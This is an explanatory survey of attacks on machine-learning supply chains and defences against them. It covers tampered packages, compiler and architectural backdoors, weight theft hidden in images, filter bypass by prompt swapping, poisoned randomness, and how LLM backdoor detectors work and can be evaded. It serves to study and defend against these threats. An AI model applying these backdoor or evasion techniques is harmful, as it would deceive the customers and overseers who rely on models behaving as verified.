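Image resizing is another weak point. Most image models accept pictures of only one size, so a program has to shrink larger photographs first. A safe method averages all the pixels in each small block. A weaker one, called nearest neighbour, keeps only one pixel from each block. If the program shrinks a photograph to a quarter of its width and height, it keeps one pixel in 16. An attacker who alters only those pixels can make the model receive a completely different picture from the one people see.

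The compromised package makes the safe method's name refer to the weak method. The kitchenware firm's script would still contain the safe method's name, so a colleague reviewing it would find nothing wrong.

Gao and colleagues also show how to mislead a defence against model stealing. A thief learns most from inputs for which the model gives two classes nearly equal probabilities, so some services look for users who send many of them. The services identify these inputs by measuring the gap between the model's two highest probabilities, which are calculated by a function called softmax. The compromised package replaces softmax with a function that widens this gap by shrinking every probability except the highest and adding the difference to the highest.

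Suppose the real probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the attacker divides the lower two by five. They become 0.07 and 0.05, and the highest rises to 0.88. The gap between the top two grows from 0.05 to 0.81, so the query no longer looks suspicious, and the predicted class stays the same. If the service shows these numbers to users, a thief who knows the divisor can calculate the originals. A firm that tracked its model's average confidence might notice the jump, but the attacker could reduce that risk by altering only results where the top two probabilities are close.

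An attacker who compromises a networking package can bypass some content filters. A service may send each prompt to a separate program that checks whether it is harmful. The compromised package can send a harmless prompt to the checker while the model still receives the real one. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the package swaps the prompts before encryption.

### Weights hidden in pictures

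An attacker who controls the prediction function can steal the model's weights without sending thousands of queries designed to reveal them. The weights are in the same memory as the function, so it can hide them in the model's normal output.

Image generators offer the most room for hiding stolen weights in a model's output. A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, and nobody can see a change in the last bit of each number. An image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 such numbers, so it can carry 24,576 bytes at one hidden bit per number. Hiding 200 megabytes of weights would take about 8,139 images of that size, or about 509 images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A trigger can limit the hidden data to images that the thief requests.

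The calculation assumes that the service delivers its images in a lossless format, because ordinary JPEG compression alters the last bits and would ruin much of the hidden data. A language model could return its weights as text, though that would be much easier to notice. The kitchenware firm's classifier returns only a label and a score, which leaves very little room for hidden data.

### Evidence for these attacks

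These demonstrations are all short code examples. Gao and colleagues didn't measure any of them on a live service or report success rates. One example compares five pixels with a list of only four values, so it wouldn't work as printed.

The underlying Python features are real, and a competent attacker could almost certainly make such code work. It is less certain that the code would escape notice. The paper claims that a few simple tricks can bypass all existing safeguards, but the researchers did not run any detection tools on their examples.

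Many attackers would also have little reason to target the model, because someone who can run code in the process can often steal its access keys, which are useful immediately. Attacking the model makes more sense for someone who wants it to give a particular wrong answer or who wants a valuable set of weights. Insiders may have other motives. Gao and colleagues mention that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for sabotaging an AI project, but they don't explain how the intern did it.

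The researchers recommend searching every dependency's source code for attempts to change other packages. Few legitimate packages do this, so someone with machine-learning expertise could examine each case. A check inside the running program would be less reliable, because the compromised package could alter the check too.

One suggested defense is to move critical software from Python to compiled languages, which have more protections. This would help only partly, because a hostile compiled library can often access the memory of the process that loads it. Running the untrusted package in a separate process would isolate it better.

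### How much do developers discuss the risk?

Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether people who write machine-learning software pay extra attention to supply-chain attacks. They collected 549,635 issues (discussions of a problem or request) and pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from the 50 most popular deep-learning projects on GitHub.

They used GPT-3.5 to pick out anything that might concern a supply-chain safeguard, and GPT-4 to check each item against a list of safeguards. Two researchers then reviewed a sample of 200 pull requests by hand. The method had found 97.8% of the relevant ones, but about a fifth of those it flagged were irrelevant, so the shares in the table are probably a little too high.

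| Project | Issues and pull requests | Share about supply-chain safeguards | Share of closed security pull requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Lightning | 17,225 | 4.31% | 88.5% |
| Transformers | 28,867 | 3.06% | 84.2% |
| TensorFlow | 60,711 | 1.83% | 80.5% |
| PyTorch | 119,366 | 1.40% | 64.2% |
| Keras | 18,293 | 0.87% | 60.0% |

The basic frameworks generally had lower shares than the projects built on them, although a flaw in a framework affects more people. For comparison, the researchers applied the same method to 302,033 items from 50 popular Linux projects and found a similar pattern, with low shares in most projects and high shares in a few.

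This doesn't support the view that machine-learning developers are unusually careless, but it doesn't show that their software is equally secure either. The percentage is also a crude measure of attention. A beginners' course had the highest share, 14%, from only 39 items, while PyTorch's 1.40% came from 1,668 items, more than any other project listed in the paper.

In 21 of the 50 machine-learning projects, developers discussed pinning package versions in at least ten items, but usually to make results repeatable. Only six projects discussed isolating code that often, and only two discussed a process for vetting dependencies.

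PyTorch's maintainers rejected two proposals to make the packages fsspec and networkx optional. The contributor had justified the proposals as "supply chain attack risk reduction". One maintainer saw little value in removing fsspec because the package wasn't large, many people now installed PyTorch with its distributed computing features, and one of those features was gaining users.

These arguments about convenience are reasonable, but a package's size is a poor guide to its danger, because a tiny package can alter PyTorch's memory as easily as a large one. On the other hand, if most users need a package, they will install it anyway, so making it optional would protect only the users who don't need it.

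### A malicious compiler

An attacker can also put a backdoor into the tools that prepare a model for use, including compilers. A compiler turns a general description of the model's calculations into instructions for a particular processor, which makes the model faster and allows it to run on devices such as phones.

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a widely used compiler for models, so that it adds a small detector to every model it compiles. When the detector finds a trigger in the input, it replaces the model's answer with the attacker's.

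The trigger is a pattern of repetition, which in an image covers 10 by 10 pixels with three colour values each. Each of these 300 values either matches a common value or differs from it by one step, a difference too small for people to see. This allows 2³⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to try.

In text, the trigger is the spacing between repeated uses of the word "and". Seven gaps of up to nine positions each give 9⁷ combinations, or about 4.8 million. The researchers searched a copy of Wikipedia for their pattern and found no match. A defender who knew the design could still test every combination with a computer, so the text trigger is much less secure than the one for images.

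The backdoor worked every time the trigger was present and didn't change the answers to ordinary inputs. It escapes many common checks:

- Inspecting the training data or the weights reveals nothing, because the backdoor does not exist until the compiler runs. Retraining doesn't help if the firm uses the same compiler again.
- Ordinary test inputs almost never contain the trigger.
- Metamorphic testing changes a program in ways that should not affect its results and looks for differences. It finds none, since the backdoor responds only to the trigger.
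- A signature shows who released a model, but the signer may have used the malicious compiler without knowing it.
- Automated code analysis looks for mistakes such as buffer overflows, and the malicious part of the compiler contains none.

Someone who reads the compiler's source code line by line could find the backdoor, but few people read such complicated software that closely. The compiled model is even harder to inspect. When Clifford and colleagues translated one back into readable code, the backdoor made up about 600 of the 12,000 lines in one part. They knew what to look for, and they were helped by function names that an attacker could have removed.

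The service could also run the model a second time with slight random noise added to the input. The noise would break this trigger, so two very different answers would suggest a backdoor. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.

### Honest compilers and rounding errors

*ImpNet* requires a compromised compiler. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) produced a similar result with official, unmodified compilers in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*. Here the attacker publishes a model that behaves normally until the victim compiles it.

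The attack relies on rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so adding three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Compilers rearrange calculations to save time. In the researchers' tests, this changed the outputs of ordinary models by less than a millionth and left all the predicted labels the same.

An attacker can use such a tiny difference to change the model's answer. Chen and colleagues first create a trigger that produces unusually large values early in the model. They then set a threshold that these values usually stay below before compilation but exceed afterwards. Finally, they train the later layers to give the attacker's answer whenever a value exceeds the threshold.

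The tests covered six models, three compilers and two kinds of processor. Before compilation, the backdoor trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while the answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same. A customer who scans a downloaded model and then compiles it has therefore scanned a different program from the one that will run. Comparing the two versions on normal test data wouldn't reveal the backdoor either.

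The researchers also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and reported "natural triggers" in 31 of them. They looked for inputs on which a model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that a rounding error could change which was higher, and then isolated the features responsible. This shows that compiling a benign model can change its answer when the top scores are nearly tied. It isn't evidence that anyone tampered with those 31 models, and such a change is much less useful to an attacker than a planted trigger that works on any image.

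### Backdoors in the architecture

A firm that uses public code for a model would remove most backdoors by discarding untrusted weights and training new ones. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a backdoor that survives retraining because it is part of the architecture, the plan of the model's layers and connections.

Researchers added a connection that carries the original image past most of the trained layers to a later one. Fixed calculations along this path test for a checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels. One calculation gives a large number when an area contains white pixels, and another does so when it contains black pixels. The model multiplies the two results, so the product is large only if both colours are present.

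On most images, the product is close to zero and has almost no effect. When the checkerboard is present, it is large enough to overwhelm the information from the rest of the image. These calculations have no trainable weights, so neither fine-tuning nor training from scratch removes them.

The researchers trained a model on German traffic signs and fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. A backdoor from poisoned data faded, and one written directly into the weights disappeared after a single pass over the new data, but the architectural backdoor remained. They also trained models from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities. When they added the checkerboard, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, and in their example the model identified every person as Will Smith.

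The attackers could not choose Will Smith as the model's answer in advance. This design can make a model fail but can't control which wrong answer it gives, which limits its use for fraud. It also slightly reduces accuracy on normal images, though probably too little to arouse suspicion.

Checks on the data and weights miss this backdoor, but someone studying a diagram of the architecture may notice the unusual connection. That is harder when a program has designed the architecture, because such designs are often irregular. The experiments used small images and fairly small models, so they don't show how well the method would work in a large language model.

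Later architectural backdoors pose a more direct risk to hosted services. Providers often process several users' requests together as a batch to save time. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of this research, a backdoored architecture can leak or alter the answers of other users in the same batch. An attacker could do this without breaking out of a container.

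### Tampered random numbers

Machine-learning programs need random numbers for many tasks, such as shuffling training data, and usually get them from a library. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered numpy's default generator to falsify a safety measurement called *randomised smoothing*, which estimates how far someone would have to change an input to change the model's answer.

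The method adds random noise to thousands of copies of an input and counts the model's answers. If the most common answer has probability p₁, the runner-up has probability p₂ and the noise has strength σ, the input is considered safe within a distance of

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve. For example, if σ is 0.25 and the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, R is about 0.32. If faulty noise makes the probabilities appear to be 0.99 and 0.01, R rises to about 0.58, although the model is no safer than before.

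The formula is valid only if the noise follows the normal curve. Numpy's generator produces 64 random bits at a time, one of which determines whether a noise value is positive or negative. Dahiya and colleagues changed this bit to make positive values more common or, in the strongest version, to make every value positive. In that version, all the noise made the images brighter, so the method never tested darker ones.

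The test used 500 small images and compared the results where the model's answer was unchanged. The strongest version of the attack overstated R, the supposedly safe distance, by at least half for 28% of those images, and by a factor of 81 in the worst case. An attacker could then look for a deceptive change within that distance. Other versions can understate R, which wastes computing time or makes users distrust a sound result.

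Checks on the training data, weights, architecture or compiler would miss the attack because nothing is wrong with any of them. The researchers also report that a standard set of NIST randomness tests failed to catch it with the default settings. Those tests were designed for cryptography and examine the raw bits, not the noise a program makes from them.

The strongest version may still be noticeable. In a simpler experiment with the same all-positive noise, correct answers fell from 374 to 314 out of 500. A firm that knew its normal accuracy would have reason to investigate. A milder version, which changed the bit less often, overstated R by at least half for only 9% of images.

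This attack corrupts a measurement but doesn't add a backdoor to the model. Dahiya and colleagues cite other work in which attackers planted backdoors by controlling the order of clean training data. In the comparison by Clifford and colleagues, such backdoors worked 45% of the time on average, ranging from 16% to 91%.

### Conjunctive poisoning

Many scanners examine one file at a time, so an attacker may try to split an attack between files. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, did this with two files that often accompany a language model: a wrapper script that prepares the prompt and formats the model's answer, and a metadata file that holds its settings.

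The researchers hid an innocent-looking piece of text in the wrapper. They put two fingerprints in the metadata, one of the hidden text and one of the whole wrapper. Nobody can compute the fingerprint of the hidden text without a secret key, which is in neither file. When the application runs, the wrapper recomputes both fingerprints and changes the model's answer only if both match. If someone edits the wrapper's code to study it, the second fingerprint no longer matches and the attack stops working.

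The team tested this on 15 language and image-reading models, using harmless changes such as an added banner. In the five models used for the main comparison, the change was visible in 91% to 100% of cases without defences and in 68% to 82% with them. The defences were a metadata inspector, a wrapper scanner, a filter for suspicious text and digital signatures that did not cover the two files.

These percentages are hard to interpret as a test of the defences. Signatures that leave out both files can't affect what those files do, yet the change was visible less often in that test. Arif and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in formatting, reading and filtering the outputs. Testing 15 models also adds less evidence than it seems to, because the wrapper makes the change after the model has run.

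The metadata contains only settings, but the wrapper contains the code that changes the answer, and a careful reader could find that code. The attacker also has to get the secret key onto the victim's computer while the application runs. The researchers suggest supplying it through a setting on that computer, but an attacker who can do that may already have enough access for a simpler attack.

The experiment shows that an attacker can change a model's answers even when its weights have been verified. Signing the wrapper and metadata together with the model blocks this version of the attack, provided the attacker doesn't control the signing process.

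## Can a customer detect a backdoor in a finished model?

Suppose the kitchenware firm pays an outside company to train its review classifier. To check the result for a backdoor, the firm has only the weights file it receives and some labelled reviews of its own. A careful reader might spot malicious code in the source of a compiler or wrapper script, but a backdoor in the weights is only a slightly different set of numbers, which nobody can read the way they would read a script.

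### Why accuracy tests miss it

The firm's labelled reviews are unlikely to contain the trigger, so an accuracy test will probably miss the backdoor. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one genuine review in a million, a test on 10,000 reviews has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, the firm would see only one more mistake among the hundreds the model makes anyway.

Guessing the trigger is also impractical. A language model typically cuts text into tokens from a list of about 50,000, so there are roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token phrases. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 200,000 years.

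*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) posed this problem for outsourced training. The customer chooses the model's architecture and sends it to the trainer, who returns the weights. The customer accepts them if the model is accurate enough on test data that the trainer has never seen. The trainer can't add a separate component to detect the backdoor's trigger, because the customer would notice the extra parts. The same network has to learn both the normal task and the backdoor, so the researchers added copies of training images with the trigger and a wrong label. Their networks were tiny by current standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

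One experiment planted backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. It tested all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. The error on ordinary digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger. In another version, the trigger made the network add one to every digit. That network made slightly fewer errors on ordinary digits than the network without a backdoor (0.48% compared with 0.50%), so a customer choosing by accuracy would have preferred it.

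The researchers then trained traffic-sign detectors on 8,612 US images. Three had a backdoor, triggered by a small yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. These three had average accuracies between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. Each one classified more than 90% of stop signs with its trigger on them as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

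In the last experiment, a customer downloads the US model and adapts it to Swedish signs using clean images. The customer retrains the final layers from scratch and keeps the earlier ones.

| Starting model | Accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, trigger signal amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
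| Backdoored, trigger signal amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Only part of the backdoor survived the adaptation. The trigger had reduced the US model's accuracy to 1.3%, but the adapted model still classified most signs with the trigger correctly. The sticker also made signs slightly harder for the model without a backdoor to classify, so the backdoor itself explains about 11 points of the drop. The paper's summary gives a drop of 25%, which matches only the version with the signal amplified 20 times. That version was also less accurate on ordinary signs, so a customer might have rejected it. The experiment also favoured the attacker, because the customer kept the layers in which the network had learned to detect the trigger.

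### Undetectable backdoors

Over the following years, researchers invented detectors and then attacks that evaded them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases detection is impossible.

In one example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier. The trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to alter any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. With unlimited computing time, the bank might still find the backdoor.

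Suppose first that the bank can only send inputs and read the answers. The trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier by using a digital signature, a cryptographic tool often used to prove who published a file. A secret key produces a signature for a message, a public key checks it, and nobody can practically forge one without the secret key. The trainer adds a routine that checks whether one part of each application is a valid signature for another part. Almost every application fails the check and gets the normal answer. To get a loan approved, the trainer computes a valid signature and writes it into digits of the application that hardly matter.

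The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two classifiers differ. Seeing other people's doctored applications wouldn't help it make a new one. If the bank could read the weights, it might notice the checking routine, which this design does not hide, but it still couldn't produce a working trigger.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from a bank that has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that uses *random Fourier features*:

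h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that stay fixed, and training adjusts only the wᵢ. A malicious trainer follows the same procedure but draws the random numbers from a different source, chosen so that adding one secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, plus some number of whole turns, which have no effect. This reverses the sign of each cosine, so the sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

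The bank would have to solve a problem about grids of points, called lattices, to tell these numbers from untampered ones. Such problems underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and cryptographers believe they are hard but haven't proved it. The signature construction relies on a weaker assumption, that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Its backdoor is also harder for outsiders to exploit. In the Fourier version, anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference.

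### What the proof leaves open

The proof for visible weights applies to networks with one layer of random features that training doesn't change, not to ordinary trained networks. Ordinary networks also start with random weights, but gradient descent, the usual training method, then changes them in small steps. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the random starting values could survive such training. They also don't claim that every backdoor is undetectable, and they expect that poisoned data would usually leave traces.

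According to Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, later theory has moved in both directions. Choudhary and others extended the result to pre-trained image models, and Bogdanov and others found a class of deeper networks in which even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor. All these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights. Kaneko argues that an attacker who can only poison the training data is much more restricted, because the network has to learn the trigger from examples. If a trigger is easy enough to learn that way, somebody with the weights can also reconstruct it. If this argument is right, a dishonest trainer is a greater risk to the firm than an honest one who used a tampered dataset.

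A little extra training won't necessarily remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that a malicious trainer can rebuild any network so that gradient descent doesn't change it. But a firm that tried to fine-tune such a model would probably notice that the training had no effect, so the trick is better suited to models that customers use as delivered.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

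Even when a backdoor is impossible to detect, the customer may be able to make it harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, and it gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, then for y − u, and then for the sum of those two results. Each request looks random, so all three answers are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly correct even if the program always gets x + y wrong when asked directly.

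A customer can do something similar with a model if the correct answers lie close to a linear function, in which each input number adds a fixed multiple of itself to the total. To get an answer for a suspicious input, the customer picks two random points on a straight line with it, asks the model about those, and extends the line through the two answers. The customer repeats this several times and takes the median result. Because the method for choosing the points makes each one, taken separately, look like an ordinary input, the attacker could spoil the result only by making the model wrong on many ordinary inputs, which an accuracy test would reveal.

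The supplier doesn't have to be honest and the customer doesn't have to see the model's weights, but the task has to meet certain conditions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have proofs for tasks whose answers are close to a linear function, to a polynomial, or to certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. Extending the line also magnifies errors. In the basic linear version with n input numbers, the model has to be 20n times as accurate as the answer the customer wants, or 20,000 times for 1,000 inputs. An improved version reduces this growth if the errors in the true labels are not malicious.

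This method is currently of little use to the kitchenware firm, because whether a review is favourable is not a linear function of its words, and nobody knows how to pick two random reviews that lie "on a line" with a third. The researchers describe their work as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real systems.

The 2022 paper had suggested a simpler treatment, a form of randomised smoothing. This works if the customer adds noise that is larger than the attacker's change to the input, but a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

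### Detectors for language models

Detectors do better against backdoors that researchers plant by ordinary training. The largest programme to test them was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights, is fast but gets much worse on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes more computing but was more successful as models grew.

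The testers measured how often a detector gave a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 100%. Every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried 12 models with less reliable triggers, scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to 50%. An unreliable trigger may be good enough for an attacker who can try it many times.

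Three detectors from 2026 differ in what they require the customer to have. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft that runs the suspect model. Khilar's detector only reads the model's weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a detector that needs neither the weights nor the base model, and feeds a model's answers back to it as new questions. The table's figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

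| Detector | What the customer needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | 36 of 41 with a fixed response; most of six that produce insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar's weight reading | The weights, the original base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models, in a separate test |
| Feeding answers back | Only the model's answers | A trigger in 2.16% of attempts | 2 in 1,185 attempts |

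#### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. When given only the markers that separate the turns of a chat, such a model may print pieces of those examples, including the trigger. The paper's scanner collects this text and tests short passages from it. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answer much more predictable. Fragments of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

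The scanner was tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may also have trouble when the trigger is a subject rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 texts without a prompt, only one related to the trigger. This experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step.

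#### Reading the weights

Khilar asks which token the fine-tuning affected unusually strongly. Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model in one part of the network, and let xₖ be the numbers that represent token k when it arrives there. The size of ΔW·xₖ shows how much the change matters for that token. This raw value, σ(k), is nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of the same base model affects much the same tokens. The method therefore compares it with clean fine-tuned models:

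z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement among the clean models. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token with the highest score out of 49,152 was "ledger".

The 14 successes came from two small models with about 360 million parameters each, and a single researcher did the work. Khilar also defeated the method in further tests. One attack put the backdoor in deeper layers than the method reads and made harmless-looking changes to the earlier ones, after which the method found none of 16. Another trained the model to keep the score low. It evaded the method in all eight models tested, across two triggers, and the triggers still worked every time. The other two detectors may have similar weaknesses.

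#### Using only the answers

The third method found a trigger in 2.16% of single attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a customer would need about 105 for a 90% chance of finding a trigger. The rate varied between the six models and was 7.0% for Qwen-3. Asking the same question repeatedly, instead of feeding answers back, found a trigger in 0.83% of attempts overall and in none for Qwen-3.

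### False alarms and removal

Finding no false alarms among 13 clean models is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Even a 5% rate would be a problem for a company that scans 1,000 models, one of which has a backdoor, because it would get about 50 false alarms.

It isn't always clear what should count as a false alarm. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the words "Respond Spanish:" make an ordinary model switch language, much as a trigger would. The post concludes that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Microsoft's results contradict the strongest form of this claim, because its scanner found most of the planted backdoors without being told their purpose. Harmless triggers remain a problem, and Reese and colleagues found that models also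 develop exploitable shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grass.

Searching for triggers can cause similar confusion. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), a detector found strings that made backdoored models answer harmful questions almost as reliably as the planted triggers did. Most were gibberish and looked little like the planted triggers. Such a string shows that the model has a weakness, but a customer can't tell from the string alone whether anyone planted that weakness.

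A customer who finds a backdoor is usually better off discarding the model. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, since treatment can weaken a backdoor without fully removing it. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that had revealed the trigger, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Those weights carried a trace of the trigger, but the model could respond to it without them.

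The firm can also keep the model and watch for suspicious inputs while it runs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores of 98.7% to 99.2% for distinguishing triggered inputs from ordinary ones in Llama 3.1 8B, on the same kind of measure as TrojAI, but that test used a simple trigger. In TrojAI, classifiers that used a language model's internal values scored 99.8% when the planted response came directly after the trigger, but 86.5% when it could appear anywhere later in the text.

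### Checking the training instead

The firm could instead ask the company to prove how it trained the model. Jia and Yaghini (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer keep a log with copies of the weights at many points, the data used between them and the training settings. The customer picks some steps, repeats them and compares the results. As *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) sets out the rule, a step is valid if

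d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

where θᵢ is the logged set of weights, xᵢ the data for that step, g the training procedure, d a measure of distance and ε the permitted difference. The customer can't set ε to zero, because graphics processors introduce small variations and an honest repetition rarely gives identical weights.

Jia and Yaghini argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training. Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described a forgery that takes less work, in which the attacker slightly alters the data in the log until each step appears to lead to the next set of weights. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented attacks that always produce an acceptable forgery, and noted that the original proposal had no formal proof of security. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Choi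 and others suggested a repair in 2023 that keeps the starting weights and data order fixed and tests what the model has memorised. Choi and others tested the repair only against single attacks, not combinations.

Logs also take up a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with 13 billion parameters takes 26 gigabytes, so 1,000 copies take 26 terabytes. Checking only a few steps saves money but may miss a short manipulation. If a trainer tampers with 10 steps out of 1,000 and the customer checks 50 at random, the chance of catching at least one is about 40%.

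Repeating the whole training avoids sampling but costs as much as the original job. The second model's weights would also differ slightly from the first's, so the firm couldn't simply compare the files. The firm could instead pay a second company to train a model independently, then run both models and treat any disagreement as a warning. That would catch a trigger when somebody used it, unless both companies had trained on the same poisoned data. The firm would also have to investigate many harmless disagreements.

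With attested hardware, the processor records which program it loaded and signs the record with a key built into the chip. The customer doesn't have to repeat the computation, but has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and anyone who extracts the key can forge the record. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation don't require that trust, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that producing one takes considerably more work than the training it verifies.

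None of these records is enough if the trainer controls the random numbers. A trainer can plant the Fourier backdoor while following the agreed procedure on the agreed data, so even a perfect proof of the computation would not reveal it. The customer has to supply the random numbers, demand proof that they are genuine, or get them from several independent servers, at least one of which is honest. The customer also has to check the data separately, because a truthful log of training on poisoned reviews is still valid.

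All of this assumes that the customer knows the correct procedure and only needs someone to carry it out. If the kitchenware firm hired the company for its expertise, the company also chose the data, the settings and the architecture. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider that case much harder and leave it to future work.

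## Which safeguards would have stopped these attacks?

Proving how someone trained a model is still too expensive for the kitchenware firm. Most safeguards in use check simpler things, such as whether a file is the one its publisher released and where the publisher built it.

### Fixed versions and waiting periods

Pinning a package by its version label alone gives weak protection, because someone could attach the label to different code, as the attackers did with Trivy's tags in March 2026. Pinning the hash as well is safer. The firm records each file's hash in a lockfile, and the installer rejects any download that doesn't match. Container images and models on a hub also have identifiers that depend on their contents, so the firm can pin those too.

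As Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing is for the bad days*, a hash can't show that a firm recorded the right file. A firm that created its lockfile at noon UTC on 24 March could have pinned a malicious version of LiteLLM.

The firm can also wait before installing new releases. The malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx releases of 2026 were each on PyPI for less than four hours, so an installer that ignored anything less than a day old would have skipped them all.

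Waiting to install new releases works only if somebody else finds the problem first. It also delays security fixes, so the firm needs a way to make exceptions for them. Making an exception would have been difficult for the Transformers flaw fixed in March 2026, because the release notes barely mentioned the fix.

### Publishing without a stored token

Under trusted publishing, a project's developers tell the package index which build workflow may release their package. The workflow then gets a new, short-lived credential for each release. PyPI has offered this since April 2023 and recommended it to the developers of LiteLLM and Telnyx after the March attacks. Both projects adopted it.

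In LiteLLM's October attack, the attackers used stolen developer accounts to change the release workflow and start it. This contradicts a claim by Mozilla.ai, which offers an alternative to LiteLLM. In *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), Mozilla.ai says that none of its maintainers holds a publishing token and concludes that "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package".

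### Rebuilding a file to check it

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets exactly the same file. An outsider can then rebuild a package and compare hashes. In the March attack on LiteLLM, the source code stayed clean while the published package was malicious, so a rebuild would have exposed the difference. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux distribution, pass such tests.

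Repeating a model's training rarely gives identical weights, but some later steps, such as *quantisation*, are easier to repeat. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Many people run quantised models, and someone other than the original developer often does the rounding, in which case the developer's signature doesn't cover the rounded file.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF model repositories. In 148 of them, an outsider could obtain the inputs, such as the original weights. None recorded the compiler and settings used to make the file, so none met the researchers' standard for independent checking. This is partly because the GGUF format has no field for that information.

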